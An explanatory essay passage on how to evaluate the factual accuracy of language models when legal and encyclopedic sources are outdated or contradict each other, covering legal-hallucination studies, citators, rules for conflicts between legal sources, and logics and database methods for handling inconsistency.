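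A database that contains both *Chevron* and the decision that overruled it has evidence for and against the third claim. Searching for more evidence could make the problem worse, because federal courts had cited *Chevron* in over 18,000 opinions, according to the Cato Institute. A verifier that reads only the ten best matches might miss the overruling decision. An evaluator who preferred the value with the most references, as Li did for museum founding dates, would choose the old rule.

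The evaluator has to add a rule about time and authority. One possible rule is that when the Supreme Court overrules its own decision, the later ruling prevails for any claim about the law after that day. This rule gives the right verdicts on the third claim, but the evaluator still can't delete *Chevron* from the database. The law firm Hogan Lovells explains that earlier rulings that particular agency actions were lawful, including *Chevron*'s own ruling on the Clean Air Act, keep their force as precedents. A database that marks whole decisions as valid or invalid cannot represent a decision that was only partly overruled.

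The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program (2024) quotes a passage of *Loper Bright* under which courts must respect a statute that delegates authority to an agency within constitutional limits. The opposite claim, that courts never have to respect an agency's choices, is therefore also wrong. The decision interprets a federal statute, so it does not govern how state courts treat state agencies. The phrase "US courts" was too broad even before the change.

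An outdated rule is sometimes the right one to use. *TEMPO* (2026) concerns forecasts of past events for which a model may use only information from before a cutoff date. It approves of a forecast that relied on *Chevron* deference because this was established doctrine at the cutoff. An evaluator who applied today's law would mark that reasoning wrong.

### Testing models on court records

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, measured how much general-purpose models knew about US case law. They sampled 5,000 decisions from each of the three federal court levels and sent more than 800,000 queries to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. The study's methods are still useful, though all four models are now old.

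For nine of its 14 tasks, the researchers compared each answer with metadata, meaning recorded details about a decision such as its court, author and outcome. They assembled these from several legal databases. Some of GPT-4's error rates, after it had seen example answers, were:

| Question | Courts | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a real case? | Supreme Court | 18.1% |
| Which court decided it? | District courts | 83.1% |
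| Did the court affirm or reverse? | Supreme Court | 45.2% |
| In what year did the Court overrule it? | Supreme Court | 72.5% |
| Does this decision agree with that one? | Supreme Court | 44.9% |

Guessing would produce an error rate of about 50% on the questions about affirming and agreement. Across all nine tasks, the models' error rates ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. Every model did best on Supreme Court cases and worst on cases from the district courts, where most federal cases begin.

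The design of a task could make a model look better or worse than it was. The main existence test used only real cases, so a model that always answered yes would have made no errors. Llama 2, after seeing examples, did not confirm that any of the cases existed. Dahl and colleagues also asked models for the year in which the Court had overruled a case that it had never overruled. Llama 2 did much better than GPT-4 on this test, supplying a year only 2.7% of the time compared with 53.1%, but mostly because it tended to reject the premise of any question.

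The researchers also counted a refusal as a non-hallucination. This may explain why GPT-4's error rate for quotations from appeals-court decisions was 0.1% without examples and 63.7% with them. GPT-4 probably refused to quote anything until it had examples to follow, although the paper describes refusals as rare overall.

No database recorded the answers to the other five tasks, which included stating a decision's central holding. Dahl and colleagues therefore asked a model each question twice, with some randomness in its responses, and had GPT-4 check whether the two answers contradicted each other. GPT-4's own answers about central holdings contradicted each other for 60% of Supreme Court decisions and 83% of appeals-court decisions.

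The paper treats these figures as lower bounds, because a model that repeats the same mistake doesn't contradict itself. GPT-4's contradiction rate for the later history of Supreme Court cases was only 8%, since it tended to say that the litigation had ended there, even though the Court often sends cases back. But only one of two contradictory answers has to be wrong, so contradictions in 60% of pairs show that at least 30% of the individual answers were wrong. The contradiction rates are therefore not directly comparable with the error rates in the table.

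### Correct answers and supporting citations

The models in *Large Legal Fictions* had to answer from memory. Companies that sell legal databases claimed that their AI tools would largely avoid hallucinations by looking up documents first. Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested this claim in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) on LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. The *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* published the study in 2025.

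The researchers publicly registered their 202 queries in advance so that they could not select questions the tools had failed. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 depended on the jurisdiction or on recent changes in the law, 30 were about simple facts, and 22 contained a false premise.

Legal experts graded the answers by hand, first for correctness and then for grounding (whether the cited sources support the answer). Suppose a tool correctly says that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. The answer is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established that right, misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning, and ungrounded if it cites nothing. An answer counted as a hallucination if it was incorrect or misgrounded, and as incomplete if it was ungrounded or the tool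 refused to answer.

The last column shows the hallucination rate if incomplete answers do not count:

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, without incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated equally often, but Ask Practical Law AI gave far fewer complete answers. All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did on the same questions. The grading was fairly reliable. An additional grader independently labeled 48 of the responses and agreed with the original label on 41 of them (85.4%).

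Many of the errors involved real documents. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI cited a real decision by someone else. Westlaw's tool output a claim that a court had recognized players' ownership of what they created in an online game, but the judge was only describing the defendant's announcement. Another of its answers described the Nebraska Supreme Court reversing the US Supreme Court on federal law, which is impossible. Sources that came from the wrong court or jurisdiction, or had been overruled, contributed to 38% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 23% of Westlaw's.

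One of the study's verdicts soon went out of date. Ask Practical Law AI generated the statement that people under domestic-violence restraining orders could be barred from buying guns in the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. In the June 3, 2024 version of the study, Magesh and colleagues marked this as a hallucination because the appeals court there had struck down the relevant federal law. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling on June 21. A grader would now probably call the statement correct but misgrounded, because the article the tool cited reported the opposite. Graders who judge correctness and grounding separately can update one verdict without changing the other.

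### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, from May 2024, included Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Thomson Reuters objected that Ask Practical Law AI was not meant for research on cases and statutes and was designed to decline many such questions. This limitation explains the tool's incomplete answers better than its false ones. LawNext (2024) added that the study quoted an executive's claim about hallucinations without mentioning that he was describing the Westlaw product.

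According to Magesh and colleagues, Thomson Reuters refused them access to its Westlaw tool three times, then provided it after the first results came out. The tool was more accurate than Ask Practical Law AI but hallucinated about twice as often.

Thomson Reuters responded that its internal tests, based on how customers used the tool, showed about 90% accuracy, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). Both this figure and the 42% could be right, because Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions and do not present their rates as estimates for everyday use. But outsiders would need to see the company's questions and grading rules to know what the 90% means.

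Part of the dispute was about the word "hallucination". In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (2024), Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, prefers "errors", because many people use "hallucination" only for fabrications. LexisNexis had promised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and its links did lead to real documents. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* for every question would meet that standard. The promise covered whether a source exists, but users also need to know whether it supports the answer and is still good law.

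### Recent models and the date of the law

*Commit or Abstain?* reports that rates of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently across eight generations of ChatGPT models, and that GPT-5.1 did worse than the best GPT-4o release from mid-2024.

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested systems that retrieve legal texts before answering. The 317 test questions covered the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in English, and Luxembourg's civil code, in French. A system that combined keyword search with GPT-5 made at least one unsupported or contradicted claim in 20.1% of its GDPR answers and 8.3% of its civil code answers. The worst systems did so in nearly half of their answers.

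Das and colleagues also report a stricter rate that counts only contradicted claims. By definition, it should not exceed the broader rate. On the civil code, however, it was 16.6% for the GPT-5 system, twice the broader rate, and it also exceeded the broader rate for three of the other seven systems. The two measures may compare answers with different texts. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the figures can't show how often an answer conflicts with the law and how often it merely goes beyond the sources.

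Several studies have looked at whether models apply the right version of a law. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026), models scored above 70% when a new version of a statute governed the case and below 25% when the old one did. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) found that web search also favored newer provisions on questions about the past. Systems did much better when they extracted the date of the events, then excluded versions of the statute that did not apply then.

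An evaluator may need to know both when the events happened and when the question was asked. A contract from 2018 may fall under the statute as it stood then, even if a user asks about it in 2026. Many tests include neither date. *CALRK-Bench* (2026), which covers Korean law, notes that most legal benchmarks take the governing rule as given and do not test whether it is still valid.

Models also have trouble with case law that has changed. *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) tested models on 236 pairs of decisions in which one overruled the other. Even the best models correctly identified only about 80% of the overruled decisions in the most recent period, from 1954 onward, and did worse on earlier ones. Only 17 pairs date from before 1882, so the results for that period are imprecise.

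### How often citators disagree

Lawyers usually check the status of a decision with a citator, a commercial service that lists the later decisions citing it and flags those that criticize, limit or overrule it. The three main citators in the United States are Shepard's from LexisNexis, KeyCite from Westlaw and BCite from Bloomberg. They seem to provide ready-made reference answers for an evaluator, and Dahl and colleagues used Shepard's labels to decide whether two decisions agreed.

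In 2018 Paul Hellyer, a law librarian, compared the three services on 357 pairs of citing and cited decisions that at least one service had labeled negative. Niedringhaus (2019) reports in *Is it a “Good” Case?*, a review of Hellyer's study, that all three agreed on negative treatment in only 53 pairs, or 15%. Hellyer judged that Shepard's and KeyCite had each missed or mislabeled about a third of the negative relationships, and BCite more than two thirds. He concluded that the result of checking a case depends mainly on which citator the lawyer uses.

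The 85% disagreement rate applies only to pairs that at least one service had flagged, because Hellyer selected only those. His sample left out the many citations that none of the services considers negative, as well as any negative treatment that all three had missed. The services may also have improved since 2018. But evaluators need a citator to identify overruled and criticized decisions, and a model could pass or fail depending on which company's labels the evaluator had bought.

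Even an accurate flag may not settle whether a particular claim is true, because the flag applies to the decision as a whole. Vanderbilt University Library warns researchers that a later court may have rejected a decision on an issue other than the one they care about. For example, *Chevron* has been overruled on another issue, but its ruling on the Clean Air Act still stands.

A decision that no court has overturned can still state outdated law. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about abortion law, it described a constitutional standard that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. It cited a decision that described the old standard but had not been overturned and had a positive Shepard's symbol. In other answers, Westlaw's tool repeated a statement from an overruled decision without citing the decision, so a citator had no citation to flag.

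### When legal sources conflict

Lawyers have three traditional rules for resolving conflicts between legal sources, and together these form a conflict policy. A higher source prevails over a lower one, a later one over an earlier one, and a more specific one over a more general one. The rule about later sources covers the Supreme Court's change of position in *Loper Bright*. The veteran's appeal is a case of the rule about specific sources, because the 60-day limit for cases involving the government overrides the general 30-day limit, much as a rule about penguins overrides one about birds.

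The rules can point in different directions. Suppose a model claims that the lighthouse museum at Alder Point may open on Sundays, and the database contains three sources:

| Source | Content |
|---|---|
| National statute, 2010 | Lighthouse museums may open on Sundays |
| National statute, 2020 | All museums must close on Sundays |
| City ordinance, 2024 | The Alder Point museum may open on Sundays |

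The ordinance is the latest and most specific source, but it ranks below the statutes and can't override them unless they give cities that power. The two statutes have equal rank, so the database supports the claim if the more specific one prevails and contradicts it if the later one does. Courts often presume that a general statute leaves an older, more specific one in force, but they drop this presumption if the legislature clearly meant to replace it. The evaluator therefore has to work out what the legislature intended, which can't be determined by ranking sources by date and level.

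Two federal appeals courts of equal rank can interpret the same statute differently, so a claim about it can be true in Texas and false in California until the Supreme Court resolves the conflict. Within a single federal appeals court, a three-judge panel generally can't overrule an earlier panel. If two panel decisions conflict, the earlier one usually prevails, even though newer sources ordinarily supersede older ones. The full court can overrule either panel.

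A conflict between documents therefore doesn't always mean that the law is unsettled. Lexis+ AI produced an answer stating that the Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, had no definitive standard of causation for certain claims about family and medical leave. The answer cited one recent decision of that court and two older lower-court decisions that disagreed with it. Magesh and colleagues marked the answer as a hallucination because the recent decision controls. An evaluator who labeled every such conflict "unsettled" would have accepted the answer.

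A program can apply some of these rules, since case metadata include the court and the date. It is harder to automate judging which of two rules is more specific, or whether a later court rejected all or only part of an earlier decision. An evaluator should publish the order in which the rules apply and have a lawyer review cases where the rules conflict.

### Whether hard questions have right answers

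Some legal questions remain open to argument even after lawyers have applied every rule of precedence. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that general rules have a clear core of meaning and an uncertain edge. A ban on vehicles in a park plainly covers cars, but it may be unclear whether it covers roller skates. Hart thought that existing law provides no answer in such a case, and that the judge makes new law by choosing one.

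Ronald Dworkin argued that the law contains principles as well as rules, and that these nearly always determine a right answer, even in hard cases. One of his examples was *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 decision in which a New York court refused to let a man inherit from the grandfather he had murdered. The statute on wills contained no exception for murderers, but the court relied on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. For Dworkin, the right answer follows from the principles that best fit and justify the law as a whole. Competent lawyers may disagree about what it is and may be unable to prove it.

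The two views have different consequences for an answer key. Suppose a model is asked whether the ban on vehicles covers electric scooters, before any court has ruled on this:

| Model's answer | Verdict on Hart's view | Verdict on Dworkin's view |
|---|---|---|
| The ban covers scooters | Unsettled | True or false, though nobody may be able to prove which |
| The law does not settle this | True | False |
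| No court has ruled, and there are good arguments on both sides | True | True |

If Hart is right, any answer key that gives a single answer to this question is wrong. If Dworkin is right, such a key could be correct, but agreement among several lawyers would not prove it, because they might all have overlooked the better argument.

The views also differ on what to do when a court later decides that the ban covers scooters. For Hart, the court has made new law, so the key should change only for answers given after the decision. For Dworkin, a court that decides correctly has recognized what the law already required, so a model that gave the same answer a year earlier was right. But he also thought courts can decide wrongly, so the ruling doesn't prove the earlier answer was correct.

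I think evaluators can write a usable answer key without resolving this debate by recording the state of the authorities, as in "no appeals court in this state had decided the question by October 2026". Taranukhin and Shwartz similarly label a claim as unsettled when reasonable authorities conflict or no controlling authority resolves the issue. Both Hart and Dworkin could accept that label as a description of the sources. Taranukhin and Shwartz would also let a model argue for one side if it states the current law accurately, presents its view as an argument and discloses the authorities against it.

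## How to judge claims when the knowledge base contradicts itself

Courts can often resolve conflicts between statutes by checking which one ranks higher or came later, but Wikipedia has no rule that decides which of two articles prevails. Semnani and colleagues give an example of such a conflict. According to one Wikipedia passage, François de Bourbon-Montpensier, a French nobleman born in 1492, received the title of Duke of Châtellerault in 1515. A table about the title gives its creation year as 1492. François was the first duke, so if a title has only one creation year, the passage and the table can't both be right.

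The knowledge base then contains three statements:

- The title's creation year is 1515 (the passage).
- The title's creation year is 1492 (the table).
- A title has only one creation year (the rule).

Suppose a knowledge base contains three statements about a title, and any two of them are consistent but all three are not. Models make three claims about the title's date: that it is 1515, that it is 1492, and that it is 1515 or earlier. The last claim is vaguer, and it is true whether the title dates from 1492 or 1515.

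### Why a contradiction proves everything

In classical logic, a set of statements entails a claim if the claim is true in every situation in which all the statements are true. An evaluator might therefore label a claim true whenever the base entails it. With the three statements about the dukedom, this test approves any claim at all, including that Mount Everest is in Belgium:

1. The title's creation year is 1515 (passage).
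2. The title's creation year is 1492 (table).
3. A title has only one creation year (rule).
4. The title's creation year is not 1492 (from 1 and 3).
5. The title's creation year is 1492, or Mount Everest is in Belgium (from 2, because "X or Y" is true whenever X is true).
6. Mount Everest is in Belgium (from 5, because line 4 rules out 1492).

The same argument works for "Mount Everest is not in Belgium", so the knowledge base entails every claim and its negation, which logicians call explosion. If an evaluator applied this test to all of Wikipedia, every model would have a factual precision of 100%, and every claim would also count as contradicted.

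The same result follows more directly from the definition of entailment. Statements entail a claim when no situation makes all of them true and the claim false. No situation makes all three statements true, so they entail the claim about Everest.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) credits William of Soissons, a twelfth-century logician, with discovering the step-by-step argument that a contradiction entails everything. Nobody in antiquity seems to have accepted this conclusion, and logics that accept it, called explosive, became standard only toward the end of the nineteenth century. A logic is paraconsistent if a contradiction does not entail everything. One way to build one is to reject the inference from "X or Y" and "not X" to "Y", as the Cologne School did in the late fifteenth century. This inference normally works because "not X" excludes X, but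 here the knowledge base contains both.

Scientists have also reasoned from inconsistent theories without accepting every claim. In Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, an electron orbits the nucleus without radiating energy, but the theory also included Maxwell's equations, under which such an electron must radiate. Physicists drew only some conclusions from the theory.

### Why benchmarks do not collapse

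Benchmarks avoid explosion because a program retrieves only a few passages from the knowledge base, and a person or a language model judges whether these support the claim. Neither the passage nor the table mentions Everest, so no sensible judge would accept the claim that Everest is in Belgium.

Even the definition of inconsistency that Semnani and colleagues use relies on this kind of judgment, because a reader has to decide whether the evidence "refutes" a fact. The evidence could be the whole of Wikipedia, so if "refutes" meant "entails the negation in classical logic", a single contradiction would entail the negation of every fact in Wikipedia and make them all inconsistent.

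The cost of avoiding explosion in this way is that the verdict depends on what the search returns:

| The search returns | Dates from 1515 | Dates from 1492 | Dates from 1515 or earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the passage | Supported | Contradicted | Supported |
| Only the table | Contradicted | Supported | Supported |
| Both | Depends on the judge | Depends on the judge | Supported |
| Neither | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled |

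Two models that give the same year can therefore receive opposite verdicts if the evaluator changes search engines between tests. Retrieving more passages makes the judge more likely to see both dates, but it still needs a policy for choosing between them.

### Claims that need several steps

The problem is worse when a claim depends on several statements in the base. Suppose a model claims that François was an adult when he became the first duke. To check this, the evaluator needs both his birth year and the year he became duke. He was 22 or 23 if the passage is right and a newborn if the table is right, so the conflict over the date changes the verdict even though the claim doesn't mention a date.

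A program can also combine statements from opposite sides of a conflict. If it uses the passage for the year François received the title and the table for the year the title was created, it will infer that the title was 23 years old when he received it. This inference makes the two dates compatible, but it is false whichever date is correct, because François was the first duke.

The rate of contradiction in Wikipedia gives a rough idea of how often this could happen. If each statement has a 3.3% chance of conflicting with another, and these chances are independent, the chance that a claim depends on at least one disputed statement is 1 − 0.967*ⁿ* for a claim that needs *n* statements:

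| Statements needed | Chance that at least one is disputed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3% |
| 3 | 9.6% |
| 5 | 15.4% |
| 10 | 28.5% |

These figures could be too low, because 3.3% is a lower bound, or too high, if conflicts cluster in the same articles. A disputed statement also doesn't always affect the verdict. For example, "1515 or earlier" is true whichever of the conflicting dates is correct.

### Maximal consistent subsets

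Rescher and Manor (1970), in *On inference from inconsistent premisses*, avoid explosion by reasoning only from consistent parts of the base. A subset is maximal consistent if its statements can all be true together and adding any other statement from the base would make it inconsistent. The example has three such subsets:

- the passage and the rule
- the table and the rule
- the passage and the table

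A claim is a weak consequence of the base if it follows from at least one of these subsets, and an inevitable consequence if it follows from all of them. The claim about Everest follows from none. The year 1515 is a weak consequence because it follows from the passage and the rule. It is not inevitable, because the table and the rule imply that it is wrong. The year 1492 is also a weak consequence but not an inevitable one. "1515 or earlier" is inevitable because it follows from all three subsets.

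Rescher and Manor consider weak consequences too broad, because they can contradict each other, and inevitable consequences too narrow. They therefore add a middle option, in which a claim has to follow from every preferred subset. Most of their paper is about how to choose which subsets to prefer. One of its applications is processing reports that contradict each other, which is close to what an evaluator of language models has to do.

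The subset that keeps both dates and drops the rule is reasonable, because the rule is too strict and holds only for the title's first creation. The French crown created the title several times, including in 1548 for James Hamilton, the regent of Scotland. An evaluator who enforced the rule would mark a model wrong for correctly dating Hamilton's dukedom to 1548.

The main drawback of this method is the amount of computation it requires. If the base gives two dates for each of *n* titles and has a single rule that every title has only one date, it has 2*ⁿ* + 1 maximal consistent subsets. Thirty disputed titles produce more than a billion subsets, and Wikipedia contains far more than thirty conflicts. An evaluator can limit the computation to statements that bear on a claim, but it then has to search for them, and the verdict again depends on that search.

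### Repairs

In 1999 Marcelo Arenas, Leopoldo Bertossi and Jan Chomicki proposed a related method for databases, called consistent query answering. It leaves the contradictory data in place and changes how the database answers questions. The method treats the rules as fixed and only the data as doubtful. A repair is a version of the database that obeys every rule and differs from the original no more than necessary. In the example, one repair keeps 1515 and the other keeps 1492. The database gives only answers that hold in every repair.

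Later researchers distinguished three ways to use repairs. The cautious variant, which is the original, accepts a claim if it follows from every repair. The brave variant accepts a claim if it follows from at least one repair. The intersection variant keeps only the facts found in every repair and accepts a claim if it follows from those facts.

The cautious and intersection variants differ on the claim "1515 or earlier". The claim is true in both repairs, so the cautious variant accepts it. But the repairs have no date in common, so the intersection variant removes both dates and has no evidence left for the claim, even though the sources agree on it.

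The method that loses this conclusion is much simpler to compute. When a rule allows only one value, a program just has to delete every value that conflicts with another. The cautious variant can sometimes be almost as simple. Instead of searching for the creation year, the program searches for a creation year that doesn't conflict with any other in the database. But rewriting the question this way doesn't always work, and for some questions every known algorithm can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the database.

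The brave variant loses the fewest conclusions, but it accepts both 1515 and 1492. Two models that contradict each other would both pass.

### Belnap's four values

In 1977 the philosopher Nuel Belnap described how a computer should answer questions when the people who supply its information disagree. The computer records separately whether anyone has affirmed a statement and whether anyone has denied it, which gives four possible values:

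| | Nobody has denied it | Somebody has denied it |
|---|---|---|
| **Somebody has affirmed it** | True | Both |
| **Nobody has affirmed it** | Neither | False |

"Neither" corresponds to an unsettled claim, as the claim that Everest is in Belgium would be in this small base. Factuality tests usually lack the label "both", which applies to 1515 and to 1492. It describes the information the computer has received, so using it does not imply that the title really has two creation years.

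If an evaluator adds the rule to the base as "the year is not 1515, or it is not 1492", Belnap's logic does not allow the step from 1515 to "not 1492". To prevent explosion, the logic disallows the inference from "X or Y" and "not X" to "Y". The evaluator can get around this by treating any source that gives one year as denying all the others.

This solution can cause trouble for the claim "1515 or earlier". If a program compares the whole claim with each source, it returns "true", because the passage and the table both affirm it. But a program could instead calculate the value from its records for 1515, 1514, 1513 and so on. In Belnap's logic, an "or" statement counts as denied if each part has been denied. The table denies 1515 and the passage denies every earlier year, so the program would return "both", although neither source denies the whole claim. Comparing the whole claim with each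 source before combining the verdicts is therefore safer.

Belnap's truth values are easy to record, but using them means giving up some ordinary inferences, and they don't show which date is right. An evaluator who reports a single score must still decide whether to give credit for a claim marked "both".

### Ranking the sources

An evaluator who wants one answer can rank the sources. *A logic for reasoning with inconsistent knowledge* (Roos, 1992) treats the statements in a knowledge base as assumptions and uses a reliability relation to choose between incompatible ones, but only after a contradiction has been derived. If the passage ranks above the table, the evaluator rejects the table's creation year but can still use the table to support a claim about the last holder of the title, as long as nothing contradicts it on that point. Excluding the table entirely would lose that information.

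In *A Four-Valued Approach for Handling Inconsistency in Prioritized Knowledge-Bases*, Arieli combines priorities with four truth values to recover consistent data from a contradictory knowledge base. He notes that default rules, such as "birds fly", usually count as less reliable than rules without exceptions. A ranking can therefore apply to individual statements as well as whole sources.

Neither approach determines what the ranking should be. If the passage ranks above the table, 1515 is supported and 1492 is contradicted. If the table ranks higher, these verdicts reverse. Ranking articles above tables as a rule would be hard to justify without evidence, since some tables are carefully maintained.

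The worked examples from Liu and colleagues don't solve this problem either. In one, a news article overrides outside knowledge because the task is to summarize the article. In another, retrieved documents override the model's memory. Both policies rank one kind of source above another, but the passage and the table both come from Wikipedia. The second example also assumes that the retrieved documents are factually correct. If a search returned both the passage and the table, that assumption would be false, because the two contradict each other. Liu and colleagues claim only that evaluators should state the ranking they use, not that every task has a unique one.

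An evaluator could defend a ranking by checking a sample of past conflicts. Suppose that in a representative sample of 100 conflicts between article text and tables, the text is right in 70 and the table is right in 30. Ranking the text first would then give the right verdict in about 70% of such conflicts and the wrong one in about 30%, but the score wouldn't show which verdicts were wrong.

### Separate contexts in Cyc

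Cyc, Lenat's collection of common-sense knowledge, is divided into contexts called microtheories. Each microtheory has to be consistent, but two of them can contradict each other. For example, one about the real world can exclude vampires, while one about the novel *Dracula* includes them. A microtheory can also inherit statements from a more general one, so Cyc's editors don't have to repeat basic facts.

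This works well when the question indicates the context, such as whether a user asking about Sherlock Holmes's address means the stories or the real London.

The passage and the table could also go into separate microtheories. Neither would contain a contradiction, and the year 1515 would be right in one and wrong in the other. But a user who asks when the title originated wants to know about French history, which doesn't settle which microtheory to use. The evaluator would have to choose one, which amounts to ranking the sources for that question.

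Somebody also has to assign every statement to a context, and dividing the statements too finely prevents useful inferences. For example, François's birth year and the creation date in the table together imply that he became a duke as a newborn, which helps reveal an error in the table. A program that kept the birth year in the passage's context and the creation date in the table's context would miss this error.

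### How the verdicts compare

The table shows how each method judges the three claims. A claim counts as contradicted if its negation meets the same condition. A claim can have both labels, and it is unsettled if it has neither.

| Method | The base supports a claim if | Dates from 1515 | Dates from 1492 | Dates from 1515 or earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical entailment | It follows from the whole base | Supported and contradicted | Supported and contradicted | Supported and contradicted |
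| Weak consequence | It follows from at least one maximal consistent subset | Supported and contradicted | Supported and contradicted | Supported |
| Inevitable consequence | It follows from every maximal consistent subset | Unsettled | Unsettled | Supported |
| Brave repairs | It follows from at least one repair | Supported and contradicted | Supported and contradicted | Supported |
| Cautious repairs | It follows from every repair | Unsettled | Unsettled | Supported |
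| Intersection of repairs | It follows from the facts that all repairs share | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Belnap's values | At least one source affirms it | Supported and contradicted | Supported and contradicted | Supported |
| Ranking, passage first | It follows from the passage and the rule | Supported | Contradicted | Supported |
| Ranking, table first | It follows from the table and the rule | Contradicted | Supported | Supported |

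(The two rankings also give the verdicts for an evaluator who uses microtheories and chooses the passage's context or the table's.)

These differences can change a model's score. Suppose two models each output two claims about the title. The first claim dates it to 1515 in one output and to 1492 in the other, and the second claim in both is that it dates from 1515 or earlier. If every supported claim earns credit, both models have a factual precision of 100% with brave repairs, 50% with cautious repairs and 0% with the intersection. Of these methods, only a ranking gives the models different scores, 100% for one and 50% for the other, because the evaluator has already decided which source to believe.

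### Asking for evidence on both sides

To use any of these methods on ordinary text, an evaluator must find out whether the sources affirm a claim, deny it, or do both. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, use a language model for this, as they first proposed in 2025. They ask the model in one prompt whether it can verify a claim and in another whether it can refute it, repeating each prompt and taking the majority answer. The two results correspond to one of Belnap's four values. If the model can both verify and refute the claim, or can do neither, it abstains.

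They tested this on 400 questions with proposed answers from SimpleQA and 400 from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Half of the proposed answers were correct. Six models from 2024 and 2025 served as judges, with three styles of prompt. For comparison, the same models simply judged each answer true or false. The scores are the average of the F1 scores for the two labels:

| Test and judges | Score with one question | Score with two questions | Answers judged with two questions |
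|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, larger models | 0.633 | 0.699 | 59% |
| GPQA, smaller models | 0.559 | 0.608 | 50% |
| SimpleQA, larger models | 0.657 | 0.736 | 58% |
| SimpleQA, smaller models | 0.570 | 0.624 | 50% |

The average gain was about six points, but the two scores cover different answers. A judge asked one question had to give a verdict on every answer, while the two-question score left out the 41% to 50% of answers on which the judge abstained, and these were probably harder than average. A fairer comparison would also let the single-question judge skip its least confident verdicts. Asking two questions used about twice as many tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) and took two and a half to three times as long.

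Judges reported that they could both verify and refute about 30% of the answers. SimpleQA's writers kept only questions with one undisputed answer, so this doesn't mean that sources conflict on 30% of the questions. With one style of prompt, GPT models reported "both" for 59.0% of the SimpleQA answers and Claude models for 19.6%. The answers were the same, so the difference must come from the judges. Allen and colleagues therefore interpret "both" as a contradiction in the model's own knowledge.

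Real disputes can also be mislabeled. A judge could neither verify nor refute the claim that the discovery of America occurred in 1492, because people differ over who discovered America. Allen and colleagues describe this as a gap in the model's knowledge. If the judge had recorded what the two sides say, the claim's value would have been "both".

They also tested whether a program can keep reasoning after it finds contradictions. They wrote a small knowledge base about medicines with 28 rules and 200 facts, and deliberately included false rules, such as "benzodiazepines are not addictive". The program derived 712 further statements and asked GPT-4o about each one, which produced 92 contradictions. Of these, 25 were about opioids that the knowledge base implied were not addictive. The contradictions did not cause logical explosion, in which every statement becomes provable, and the program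 could list the disputed conclusions and go on using the others. The whole test took less than 13 minutes, nearly all of it spent on calls to the model.

These contradictions were between the base and GPT-4o's memory, and most came from errors the researchers had planted. The experiment shows that the logic works, but not that the method can find contradictions within Wikipedia. To find those, the judge would have to read Wikipedia passages instead of relying on memory.

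Allen and colleagues suggest adding retrieval in future work, with separate searches for verification and refutation. For the dukedom, one search would look for evidence that the title dates from 1515, and the other for evidence against it. The second search would be more likely to find the table, which an ordinary search might miss if it stopped at the passage. Semnani and colleagues' system, CLAIRE, already searches for opposing evidence.

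### Whether to correct the base instead

For the dukedom, the best solution is for an editor to correct the table. Semnani and colleagues call the table's date incorrect, and 1492 is also François's birth year, so someone may have entered it by mistake. Once the table gives 1515, the base supports that year and contradicts 1492, and the evaluator can keep every conclusion without a ranking. An evaluator with a frozen copy of Wikipedia can make the same correction there and publish it with the copy.

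However, correction only works for contradictions that someone has found. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that techniques for removing inconsistent information all have limited applicability and can't guarantee a consistent result. No general algorithm can detect every logical falsehood. An evaluator who corrects the known conflicts therefore still needs a method that works when others remain.

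The encyclopedia also describes the paradox of the preface, in which an author believes each statement in a book but knows that any complex book contains some false statements. Someone who accepts every statement in Wikipedia and also believes that Wikipedia contains errors is in the same position. This person's beliefs are inconsistent even if no two articles disagree, and correcting a few more articles would not change this.

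Other conflicts are not errors. Semnani and colleagues mention that some apparent contradictions about historical events or scientific classifications reflect legitimate differences between scholars or a changing consensus. The dispute over Loaita Cay, the island that three countries claim, is another example. An editor who listed only one of the countries in Wikidata would make the entry consistent but would also be taking a side in the dispute.

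A knowledge base can stay consistent about a disputed island by recording who makes each claim, but it then supports only statements about who claims the island. If a model says the island belongs to the Philippines without mentioning the dispute, the base cannot settle whether that answer is true.

An evaluator can often tell an error from a dispute by checking the sources behind each statement. A reliable copy of the document that created the dukedom should settle its date, but no document would end the disagreement over Loaita Cay. Some conflicts fit neither category. When two sources give different founding years for a museum, one may give the year the building was constructed and the other the year it opened to the public. Both dates can then stay in the knowledge base, with a note saying what each one means.
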